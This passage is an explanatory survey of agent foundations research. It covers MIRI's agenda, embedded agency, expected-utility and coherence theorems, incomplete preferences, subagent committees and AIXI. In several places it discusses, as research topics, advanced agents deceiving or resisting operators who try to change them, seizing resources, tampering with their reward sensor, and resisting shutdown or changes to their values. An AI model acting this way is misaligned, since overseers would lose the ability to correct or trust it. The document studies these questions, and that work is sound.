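# Agent foundations: formal models of agents and of how their values form

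## What agent foundations research is for, and the terms it uses

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. It studies agents in general, where an agent is anything that has some picture of the world and preferences among outcomes, and acts on both. Researchers try to define agents exactly and prove theorems about them, using probability, decision theory, logic and the theory of computation, and rarely run experiments.

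Agent foundations covers several different questions. Alex Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, says that some researchers study what an ideal agent should do, while others ask which systems count as agents, or how to design agents that are safe or limited in principle. They all hope for a theory of agents that Altair compares to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about how objects move, and to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a simple abstract machine can carry out any procedure a person could follow mechanically. Nobody has produced such a theory yet.

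Most existing models start with an agent that already has its values and describe what it would do. Far fewer describe where those values came from or what would change them.

### The 2014 agenda

The programme's best-known statement is *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI that surpasses human intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein start from the observation that an agent can reach nearly any goal more easily with more resources. Even without malice or a human-like lust for power, a machine far more capable than people would therefore, under most goals, have reason to take resources that people are using. It would also have reason to deceive or resist operators who tried to change it.

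Soares and Fallenstein draw three challenges from this: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes that early systems will contain. Four of the agenda's six research topics fall under reliability, where they saw the most questions that anyone could start on immediately. A reliable agent in their sense has an architecture that can be aligned with some goal, though not necessarily a good one, and which goal to give it is a separate problem.

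Soares and Fallenstein use an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in 2002 to explain why this work needs theory as well as the building and testing that engineers usually do. A genetic algorithm, a search that varies and selects candidate designs, was given the task of making an oscillator. It used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. If a system can find strategies outside its designers' experience, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want to understand exactly what problem the system should solve and why this particular system will solve it. The second has to wait until the system exists, but work on the first can begin now.

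Soares and Fallenstein take computer chess as their model for such work. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, could not be a mere machine, because in chess no move follows by necessity from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution. It builds the tree of all possible continuations, marks each finished game as won, lost or drawn, and works backwards, giving every earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. No computer can build the whole tree, but the solution defines what a practical program is estimating when it looks only a few moves ahead. Soares and Fallenstein want an account of that kind for intelligence in general.

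They concede that application has often come before theory, and claim only that certain insights must come first where mistakes can kill people. They also leave out a good deal on purpose. Program verification, for instance, matters greatly for safety, but many people already work on it. They prefer problems that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system. A capable system could do reliable work on computer vision, but programmers shouldn't rely on a system with incentives to mislead them to work out how to remove those incentives.

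### The agent inside its world

The mathematics the agenda inherited treats the agent as separate from its environment. In the prediction problem that Ray Solomonoff set out in 1964, the agent sees one bit at a time, and any computable process may be producing the bits, with simpler processes treated as more likely. Marcus Hutter later added actions and rewards, and his ideal solution, AIXI, is the field's standard model of a perfect learner. In both cases, the agent is connected to the world only through its inputs and, for AIXI, its actions. Real agents, which researchers call embedded agents, run on hardware that is part of the world and are much smaller than the world they have to predict.

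Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's survey "Embedded Agency" sorts the difficulties that follow into four problems. In a 2026 announcement, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen still recommends the survey as the best way to understand most of the motivation for this research.

- **Decision theory.** An outside agent can treat the world as a function that takes an action and returns an outcome. An embedded agent is part of the mechanism and will in fact take only one of its actions, so it is unclear what "the outcome if I had acted otherwise" refers to.
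- **Embedded world-models.** The agent's model of the world has to fit inside the agent. It must therefore leave out most of the world, and it cannot hold a complete copy of the agent either.
- **Robust delegation.** An agent may build a successor, or turn into one by learning and self-modification. It needs the successor to keep its aims even when the successor is too clever for it to predict.
- **Subsystem alignment.** An agent has parts, and a part that is itself good at pursuing something may work against the whole.

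The last two problems relate most directly to values. Delegation is about whether an agent keeps its values when it changes, and subsystem alignment is about how aims that nobody chose could arise inside the agent.

### The vocabulary, in one example

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel across a river. The bridge is quick but sometimes closed, and a longer road is always open. The parcel can arrive early, arrive late or not arrive at all. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, such as 10 for early, 6 for late and 0 for never. The robot also has a *world model*, its own account of how the world works and how its actions change it. This model contains a bridge, a road and a probability of 0.8 that the bridge is open. The model's *ontology* is the set of objects and properties used to describe the world.

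The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The bridge has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the road has 6, so the robot takes the bridge.

Only the relative spacing of the utilities matters, so doubling all three and adding five would change none of the robot's choices. The 6 means that the robot would be indifferent between a parcel that is certain to arrive late and a gamble with a 60% chance of an early one and a 40% chance of none. The usual argument for describing agents this way comes from coherence theorems, which show that preferences obeying certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility.

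Now put a warning light at the turning. When the bridge is closed the light is on nine times in ten; when the bridge is open it is on, by fault, one time in ten. *Bayes' rule* tells the robot how to revise its probability for a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The light can be on with the bridge open (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08) or closed (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), so the probability that it is on is 0.26. If the robot sees the light on, its probability that the bridge is open falls from 0.8 to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. The bridge is then worth about 3.1, so the road is better. If the light is off, the probability that the bridge is open rises to about 0.97, and the bridge is worth about 9.7.

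A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every history it might have seen. The robot has four simple policies here:

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always take the bridge | 8 |
| Always take the road | 6 |
| Road if the light is on, bridge if it is off | 8.76 |
| Bridge if the light is on, road if it is off | 5.24 |

*Reward*, which people often confuse with utility, is a number that a learning agent receives after it acts and that a training procedure uses to change how it acts later. Suppose a sensor on the customer's door sends the robot 10 for an early parcel, 6 for a late one and 0 for none. While the sensor works, reward and utility agree. If the robot finds that it can trip the sensor without delivering anything, it can get a reward of 10 for an outcome with a utility of 0. Soares and Fallenstein object to scoring agents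 by a reward computed from what they observe, because the agents that score best are likely to be those that seize control of their own observations.

The robot is an *idealised agent*, a mathematical model that leaves out some of the limits real agents have. It does every calculation instantly and without error. A real agent can be unsure of the result of a calculation it hasn't finished, and ordinary probability theory doesn't represent this uncertainty.

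### Three questions about values

The example leaves open the question of where the numbers 10, 6 and 0 came from. People discussing values in AI often confuse that question with two others.

An agent's values can take different forms. The robot has a single utility function over outcomes in the world. Another agent might have a utility function over its own observations, or gaps in its preferences, so that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor considers them equal. In other agents, different influences on choice might be active in different situations. Even a complete account of the form of an agent's values would not explain how the agent came to have values of that form.

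*Value learning* means gathering evidence about a utility function that is already settled. Suppose the robot is to act on the customer's utilities but does not know whether a late parcel is worth 6 or 2 to the customer. It gives each possibility a probability of one half, so the road has an expected utility of 4. With the warning light on, the bridge has an expected utility of 3.1, so the robot should take the road. The customer then complains about lateness, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to raise its probability for the lower figure to 0.9. The road's expected utility is now 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4, so the robot should risk the bridge, even though the customer's utilities have not changed.

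*Value formation* is the process by which an agent acquires values. Suppose the designers of a delivery robot never thought about lawns. During months of training, deliveries that left tracks across the grass happened to earn less reward, and the robot now goes around lawns even when no reward is at stake. Training has created a new influence on its decisions. Bayes' rule cannot describe this change, because the robot had no hypothesis about the worth of lawns for the evidence to confirm.

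The two cases look alike from outside, since in each the robot does something on Friday that it would not have done on Monday. They differ in how the robot would judge Friday's behavior on Monday. The robot that learns about its customer can work out on Monday that, if the complaint comes, the bridge will be the right choice by the standards it already has. The robot that will come to care about lawns may consider Friday's detours a waste of time, and might have reason to prevent the change if it saw it coming.

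The difference between learning values and forming them limits what a theorem can show. A proof that an agent will converge on the right utility function typically assumes that this function was among the candidates it started with. Such a proof can be a valuable result about learning, but it doesn't explain where the function comes from. Soares and Fallenstein describe the goal-specification problem as getting agents to reliably "learn what to value". That phrase could refer to either learning or forming values, though their agenda is concerned with values that people already hold.

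### Who does the work

MIRI put technical research first for most of its history. MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to governance and public awareness in 2023. In December 2020 Soares wrote that a research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI repeated this in its January 2024 strategy update. That push was separate from agent foundations, though people sometimes take the verdict as a judgement on agent foundations. MIRI continued to support both lines of work on a smaller scale.

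The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. In the newsletter, MIRI named no result that had turned out wrong and called some of the team's work "stellar".

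Some work in that tradition now takes place at Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. It brings together researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that works on the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Resolution aims to combine theory with heavy use of AI to automate research. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant funds the whole organisation, which was approaching 30 staff in the summer of 2026 according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Agent foundations is a small part of the organisation, and Gillen lists himself, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni as the people working on it. Their projects concern what concepts are, when one agent can trust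 another, and better foundations for game theory.

Gillen expects the team's work, like most AI safety work, to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon. He ranks efforts to delay or stop the race towards superintelligence above technical research.

Elsewhere the field is scattered. The essay *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025) describes Dovetail, a group trying to understand AI agents mathematically. On the forum LessWrong, where much of this research appears, the index page *Agent Foundations* lists lectures on statistical learning theory that Vanessa Kosoy posted in October 2025 and a paper of hers from April 2026. Kosoy is also on the senior editorial board of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that was taking submissions in 2026, and Hutter is on its advisory board. *Theory*, a page in a survey of AI safety research, lists only ten papers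 under agent foundations and four under "tiling agents", the study of whether an aligned agent stays aligned when it modifies itself.

### Whether the models describe trained networks

Chess programmers wrote their programs with Shannon's tree in mind, whereas developers of modern AI systems use a training procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until its outputs score well. No line of code states a utility function or a world model. The main dispute over agent foundations is whether we can learn anything about these trained networks from theorems about idealised agents. It goes back to at least 2017, when Daniel Dewey published his doubts about MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work.

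*Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Altair, 2025) defends doing this research without experiments. Altair argues that powerful agents do not exist yet, that building one to study it would be fatally dangerous by default, and that existing models do not show the phenomenon of interest. He thinks researchers already have the facts they need, namely the mathematics of computation and the rules of the learning algorithms, but do not yet understand what follows from them. His favourite comparison is with Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 by thinking about a phenomenon he wanted to engineer. He also cites cosmologists, who cannot intervene on the universe, and the nuclear physicists who got the first chain reactions mostly right at the first attempt. These two examples are weaker than the Turing one because cosmologists had telescopes and the physicists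 had years of laboratory measurements.

A commenter on Altair's essay, who writes as an outsider to AI safety, disputes the premise that there is nothing to test. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and current AI models are cheap to query. The commenter asks why a theory of agency that applies to neither should be expected to hold for the first dangerous systems. The commenter also argues that Altair's examples reflect a selection effect, since we remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that did not, and that computation may be unusually easy to formalise. Another reader replies that relativity, information theory and Turing machines all grew out of reasoning from first principles, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The commenter answers that experiments later corrected or refuted such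 theories.

Altair seems right that proving a theorem about agents requires no laboratory. But a theorem applies to a given network only if the network meets its assumptions, and a proof can't show that it does. Nor can a proof answer the commenter's best question, which is in what respects the systems we want to align are well described as agents. Altair's earlier research agenda leaves some room for such questions, since he thought that theories of this sort could make predictions and wanted a way to tell whether a machine-learning system contains an agent.

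The record so far gives the sceptics some support. Resolution, which is sympathetic to alignment theory, acknowledges that none of the existing nonprofits working on it has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. Resolution plans to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to move practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

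*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, proposes a more practical use for the definitions. Levine wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for researchers to measure whether a given system has either. An AI agent's safety depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. For example, a delivery drone with a harmless goal is dangerous if its map marks a motorway as the customer's address. Such definitions would answer much of the outsider's complaint, because researchers can find that a definition doesn't work when they try to measure with it.

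Some theorems already have assumptions that one could check in this way. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a paper under review at the Alignment Journal, extends an earlier result about agents that perform almost optimally across a wide range of goals. The result is that one can approximately reconstruct such an agent's environment by querying the agent, without looking inside it. The new version no longer requires that the agent never act at random or that it observe its environment fully. The remaining assumptions are mostly about performance, so the theorem could in principle apply to a trained network as well as to an idealised agent. It concerns what the agent knows about its surroundings and doesn't establish which goals the agent prefers, since an agent that can pursue many goals equally well might prefer any of them.

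## The expected-utility maximiser, and agents whose preferences have gaps

The delivery robot chose between bridge and road by comparing expected utilities, using the utilities 10, 6 and 0 that its designers gave it. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles are orderly enough, an observer can work out utilities from those preferences alone, and the agent chooses as though it were maximising expected utility. Much of agent foundations starts from this result.

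### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley lists the four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both hold, it is indifferent.
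- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, then for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1, it strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.
- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

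An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y.

The parcel example shows how to build u. We can assign a utility of 1 to the best outcome, an early parcel, and 0 to the worst, no parcel. Given the axioms, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good to the robot as a late parcel. For this robot, that gamble has a 60% chance of an early parcel and a 40% chance of no parcel, so a late parcel has a utility of 0.6. In a lottery with equal chances of a late and an early parcel, independence lets us replace the late parcel with its equivalent gamble. The lottery is therefore as good as a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 chance of an early parcel. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, which is its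 expected utility, and the robot prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

Only the choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. If u and v both represent the same preferences, then v = a × u + b for some positive number a and some number b. For example, setting a to 10 and b to 0 turns 0.6 into the earlier figure of 6. Because each robot's scale is arbitrary in this way, the theorem gives no meaning to the claim that one robot values an early parcel more than another does.

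The theorem establishes the form that coherent preferences take and very little else. It doesn't explain where the preferences came from, and a robot that wants parcels never to arrive satisfies the axioms just as well as one that wants them early. The axioms also apply only to preferences at a single time, so an agent could maximise one utility function on Monday and an unrelated one on Tuesday without violating the axioms.

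The theorem also doesn't imply that real agents store such a function. *Values*, a reference page on agent foundations, treats the utility function as an idealisation and lists as an open problem how else an agent might represent its values. A bare ranking is probably the weakest alternative. A robot that knew only that early is better than late, and late better than never, could not decide whether to risk the bridge.

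### Money pumps, and the argument from exploitation

The usual argument for expecting a capable agent to satisfy the axioms is that an agent that violates them will lose things it cares about. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 for the swap. It starts with A. It pays a trader 1 to swap A for C, 1 more to swap C for B, and 1 more to swap B for A. The agent now holds A again and is 3 poorer. After a hundred rounds it has lost 300. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

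This is a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses a version that charges the agent only for the last swap, so only one of its preferences has to be strong enough for it to pay. He claims that money-pump arguments can defend every axiom of expected utility theory. The careful versions assume the agent knows in advance every trade it will be offered, because an agent that loses money through ignorance may have nothing wrong with its preferences.

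People working on AI safety turned the idea into a prediction about advanced AI systems. A strategy is *dominated* if some other available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The premises of the coherence argument are that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue them. The conclusion is that such systems will be expected-utility maximisers. Proponents of the argument usually infer that these systems will also gather resources and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

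### Whether every behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that the conclusion is too weak to be worrying. For any policy, let h be the history so far and a the next action, and define U(h, a) = 1 if the policy does a after h, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises U, because it scores 1 at every step and no other policy can do better. This is true even of a robot that only twitches, which nobody would expect to seize resources. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, then knowing that an advanced system will maximise one does not help us predict what it will do.

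The best reply is to restrict what the utilities can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* is about agents that value only the final state of the world, which rules out Shah's construction. Suppose a robot turns down a guaranteed delivery to Anna for a 50% chance of a delivery to Bill, with no delivery otherwise. The next day it turns down a guaranteed delivery to Bill for a 50% chance of a delivery to Anna. If utilities depend only on where the parcel ends up, and the utility of no delivery is 0, then u(Bill) must be at least twice u(Anna) and u(Anna) must be at least twice u(Bill). This is impossible if either delivery is better than none. A utility function over histories can fit both choices by assigning 1 to whatever the robot did on each day.

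Shah's logical point still holds despite this reply, because none of the four axioms implies that the agent values only final states. That is an extra assumption, though often a reasonable one. Customers want parcels delivered and mostly don't care how the robot moves, so a developer who trains for what customers want will be selecting for distant results.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies differently. She argues that the coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they strictly permit. On this view, they describe a pressure on agents as they develop, which can matter even if it rules nothing out. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* discusses this "coherence force" and leaves open that it may be too weak to matter. That seems right, because the strength of the pressure depends on how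 an agent develops, which the axioms don't cover.

### Whether an agent must be able to compare everything

Thornley objects to the first step of the coherence argument. He went through the results cited as coherence theorems and found that none of them proves what the argument needs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Neither does Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The remaining arguments, money pumps, depend on assumptions that could be false.

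Thornley doubts the completeness axiom, which says that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. An agent can lack a strict preference without being indifferent, though the axiom can look trivial because an agent offered X or Y has to do something either way. We can distinguish the two cases by adding a small bonus to one option. If you are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, you will strictly prefer one once a dollar is added to it. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. In that case you have a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album, and your preferences are incomplete.

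An agent with gaps in its preferences can be money-pumped. Let A be the egg with the dollar, A− the egg without it, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A. It is willing to swap A for B, because it doesn't prefer A to B, and then B for A−, because it doesn't prefer B to A−. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

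The agent's preferences allow each of these swaps but require neither, whereas in the cyclic pump the agent preferred every swap it made. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that the agent strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent will refuse A− after giving up A. This doesn't require it to act against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to the album. He shows that this holds generally, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so if completeness fails, those axioms lose their support too.

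One objection is that an agent that preferred the album to A− would also refuse to swap the album for A−, so the policy may simply fill the preference gap. The two agents do behave the same way in that choice, but if A had never been on offer, Thornley's agent could still choose either the album or A−. The rest of the dispute is about whether this difference is large enough to matter.

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using preference gaps to build agents that let people shut them down. An agent with complete preferences will strictly prefer some futures to others in which someone presses the shutdown button at a different time, so it has a reason to interfere with the button. If the agent has a gap between those futures instead, it might not have that reason to interfere.

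### A committee with vetoes

Incomplete preferences also provide a simple model of how an agent could acquire values. In an earlier essay, "Why Subagents?", the alignment researcher John Wentworth represented an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee. Each member, or *subagent*, has its own utility function, and the committee makes a change only if every member agrees. It prefers Y to X when no member does worse under Y and at least one does better. When members disagree about which of two options is better, the agent has a gap between those options.

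Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Each trader maximises its own utility, and nobody can exploit the market as a whole. But he argued that the market has no utility function of its own, because the trades it will accept depend on how past trades distributed wealth. He concluded that committees were a natural alternative to the single maximiser.

He has since changed his mind, after an argument from Nate Soares. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee have a reason to make a deal, and that the deal turns them into a single maximiser. The smallest example has two members, Ada and Ben, and two possible trades, exactly one of which will come up, with equal probability. Ada's trade is worth +3 to Ada and −1 to Ben. Ben's trade is worth −1 to Ada and +3 to Ben. The committee can respond in four ways, with these average results:

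| Plan | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only Ada's trade | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only Ben's trade | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both trades | 1 | 1 |

Under unanimity, Ben vetoes Ada's trade and Ada vetoes Ben's, so each gets 0. If they commit in advance to accept whichever trade comes, each can expect 1. Each trade adds 2 to the sum of their utilities, so the committee now behaves like one agent that maximises the sum.

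This deal works because the trades are equally likely. If Ada's trade came up nine times in ten and Ben's only once, accepting both would give Ada an average of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 and Ben −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6, so Ben would refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. The members agree to always accept Ben's trade, and they draw lots once to decide whether to accept Ada's too, with a one-in-nine chance of accepting. Each trade then goes through with probability 0.1, and both members gain 0.2 on average. If the draw rules out Ada's trade, the committee from then on accepts Ben's trade and refuses Ada's, as a single agent would if it gave Ben's utility at least three times the weight of Ada's.

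Wentworth and Lorell describe two friends, David and John, who have to choose a pizza together. Both like sausage best and cheese least. Of the three toppings in between, David likes anchovy most and mushroom least, whereas John likes pepperoni most and anchovy least. So both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. These disagreements can't be treated as indifference, because anchovy would then need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, which would make those two equal. If the friends hold a mushroom pizza and are offered anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni, David vetoes it. They can agree to drop each veto with some probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer that. Wentworth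 and Lorell argue that any committee with this kind of gap in its preferences can make such a deal, and that a committee with no deals left to make is a utility maximiser.

If the argument is right, it describes a way for an agent to acquire a utility function. The agent would approve of the change beforehand, unlike the robot that came to care about lawns. The members' utilities alone do not determine which function it acquires. With the same Ada and Ben, equal odds led to a committee that weighs them equally, while odds of nine to one usually led to a committee that heavily favours Ben. Adding utilities also requires a common scale, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not provide. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 4 changes none of his preferences, but Ada's trade then lowers the sum by 1. The scale has to come from bargaining, which Wentworth and Lorell leave unspecified.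 They also take the members' values as given, so the model explains how values combine but not where they originally come from.

Wentworth and Lorell call the argument an intuitive sketch and acknowledge its weak points. It assumes that members are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract, which makes most sense if something else, such as a designer or a training process, shapes the preferences before trading starts. Members who disagree about which offers are likely may also find no contract that suits them all, though they could perhaps bet against each other instead.

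### Keeping the gaps

Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. Their committee rejects a trade whenever any member ranks the new option below the current one, without looking ahead. Suppose the two friends have a mushroom pizza and know that someone will offer them anchovy for it, and that someone else will then offer pepperoni, but only for anchovy. John vetoes the first swap, so they are left with mushroom. An agent with the same gaps in its preferences that could plan ahead would take the anchovy to get the pepperoni. The veto rule, rather than the gaps, may therefore be the problem.

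Sami Petersen formalised this idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He requires that an agent never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it, which is stronger than requiring that it never be forced into a loss. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has the agent compare whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from there and picks any that none of the others strictly dominated at an earlier point. Petersen proves that agents following the rule avoid both kinds of mistake. One version of the result holds under uncertainty even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it.

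In the table of Ada's and Ben's trades, accepting both trades is better for both members than refusing both, so the rule excludes refusing both. It allows the other three plans because none of them is better than another for both members. The agent therefore avoids the waste that Wentworth and Lorell identified, and it does so without first deciding how to weigh Ada against Ben.

Petersen then asks whether a long series of choices would gradually fill in the gaps, a process he calls trammelling. He argues that this cannot happen when the agent knows what choices may lie ahead. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone for the water. If the agent meets options it had never thought of, some gaps can close in practice, but Petersen proves that this has a limit.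 If the options are sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options within a class and none across classes, then however many choices it faces, it can always choose freely between at least as many options as there are classes. The proof assumes that no chance events intervene, and Petersen left the combination of chance and unforeseen options for later work.

Wentworth disagreed in the discussion below Petersen's article, arguing that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete, so all the trammelling happens at once. The example partly supports him, since some weighting of Ada and Ben would choose each of the three permitted plans. Petersen answered that one choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that picks the album over the egg today might pick the egg tomorrow from the same options, and a strict preference for the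 album wouldn't explain both choices. He added that an agent with gaps need not consist of subagents at all, so there may be none to strike a deal. By the end of the exchange, they agreed that the question that mattered to Wentworth was whether a capable agent following Petersen's rule would still show gaps in what it spends resources on, but they had not answered it.

Thornley and Petersen have the better argument on the narrower question, because an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid being exploited. The danger of exploitation therefore does not show that capable agents *must* become expected-utility maximisers. They might still become maximisers if training favours short-sighted vetoes followed by deals, or if complete preferences are easier to learn. Those possibilities depend on training, which none of these proofs covers.

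### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has proposed a model he calls coalitional agency. He too thinks of an agent as made up of subagents, but he expects them to keep their own goals and beliefs and cooperate under shared rules, rather than merge into a single maximiser. He wants rules that give the subagents no reason to lie to each other.

The example of Ada and Ben shows why lying is a problem for a committee that maximises a sum. When the two trades are equally likely and both members report their utilities honestly, each can expect 1. If Ben instead claims that Ada's trade would lower his utility by 4 rather than 1, the reported sum for that trade is −1, so the committee refuses it and accepts only Ben's. Ben's expected utility rises to 1.5 and Ada's falls to −0.5. Ada has the same incentive to lie, and if both exaggerate, the committee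 refuses both trades and each gets 0. Wentworth and Lorell's contract avoids this only because they assume that everyone's utilities are known.

Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what the subagents are. Parts of one program might be able to read each other's utilities directly, whereas traders in a market can't. A coalition's values could also change as members gain or lose influence, even if no member's own values change. That makes the proposal attractive as a model of value formation, but it is still a sketch, with no supporting result comparable to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

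### Whether values are preferences at all

Some critics reject an assumption shared by everyone in these disputes, that an agent's values are its preferences or the preferences of its parts. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on utility maximisation in some form. They argue that this approach borrows from economics a picture of people whose values are individual, stable and measurable on one scale, which anthropologists and many philosophers would not recognise. They also give little weight to tests finding that language models' choices are increasingly consistent with a utility function, since developers train the models with methods that assume one.

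Smart and colleagues found the papers they reviewed by following citations from four influential ones, at least three of which describe training models on human preferences or feedback, so a high count for preferences was likely. Their annotators agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so the reported 53% for "fixed" is hard to rely on. They agreed much more often about preferences, and the finding that most papers never define values doesn't depend on fine judgements.

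*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail what preferences leave out. A ranking drawn from someone's choices mixes values with habit, addiction, fashion and social pressure. A person who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether out of ambition or because others expect it. A ranking also omits reasons. It can record that someone puts honesty above convenience, but not that they value honesty because it makes trust possible. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would have enough structure to separate values from passing wants and show how values support one another. They acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

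A defender of utility functions can answer that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes choice and was never meant as a theory of what matters to people. The defender can add that one could always describe outcomes in enough detail to include people's reasons for choosing them. Edelman and colleagues reply that this would require impractically large sets of possible states. Economists have also tried to exclude preferences that people form under addiction or with poor information, but someone then has to decide which conditions count as distorting, and can't do so from the preferences alone.

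The defender's answer may be good enough for an agent whose values are already settled, because the utility function only has to predict or guide its choices. It is much less adequate for an agent whose values are still forming. Edelman and colleagues point out that, in a model made only of preferences, a society's turn against slavery looks like any other shift in taste. The committee model has the same limitation. If Ben's utilities come from a gambling habit he wishes he didn't have, the contract with Ada gives them the same weight as it would give utilities he had thought about for years and still endorsed.

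## AIXI, and agents that can rewrite their own goals

Expected-utility theory specifies what an agent should choose once it has probabilities, but not how to get them in an unfamiliar world. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is a model of an agent with unlimited computing power that includes a method for assigning those probabilities. AIXI's experiences can't change its goals, so it's a useful starting point for asking what an ideal agent would do if it could change its own.

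### Solomonoff's prior

Hutter built on Solomonoff's method of prediction, which treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where a sequence of bits comes from. Let U be a universal computer, one that can run any program, and let ℓ(p) be the length of program p in bits. The prior probability that the sequence starts with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output on U starts with x

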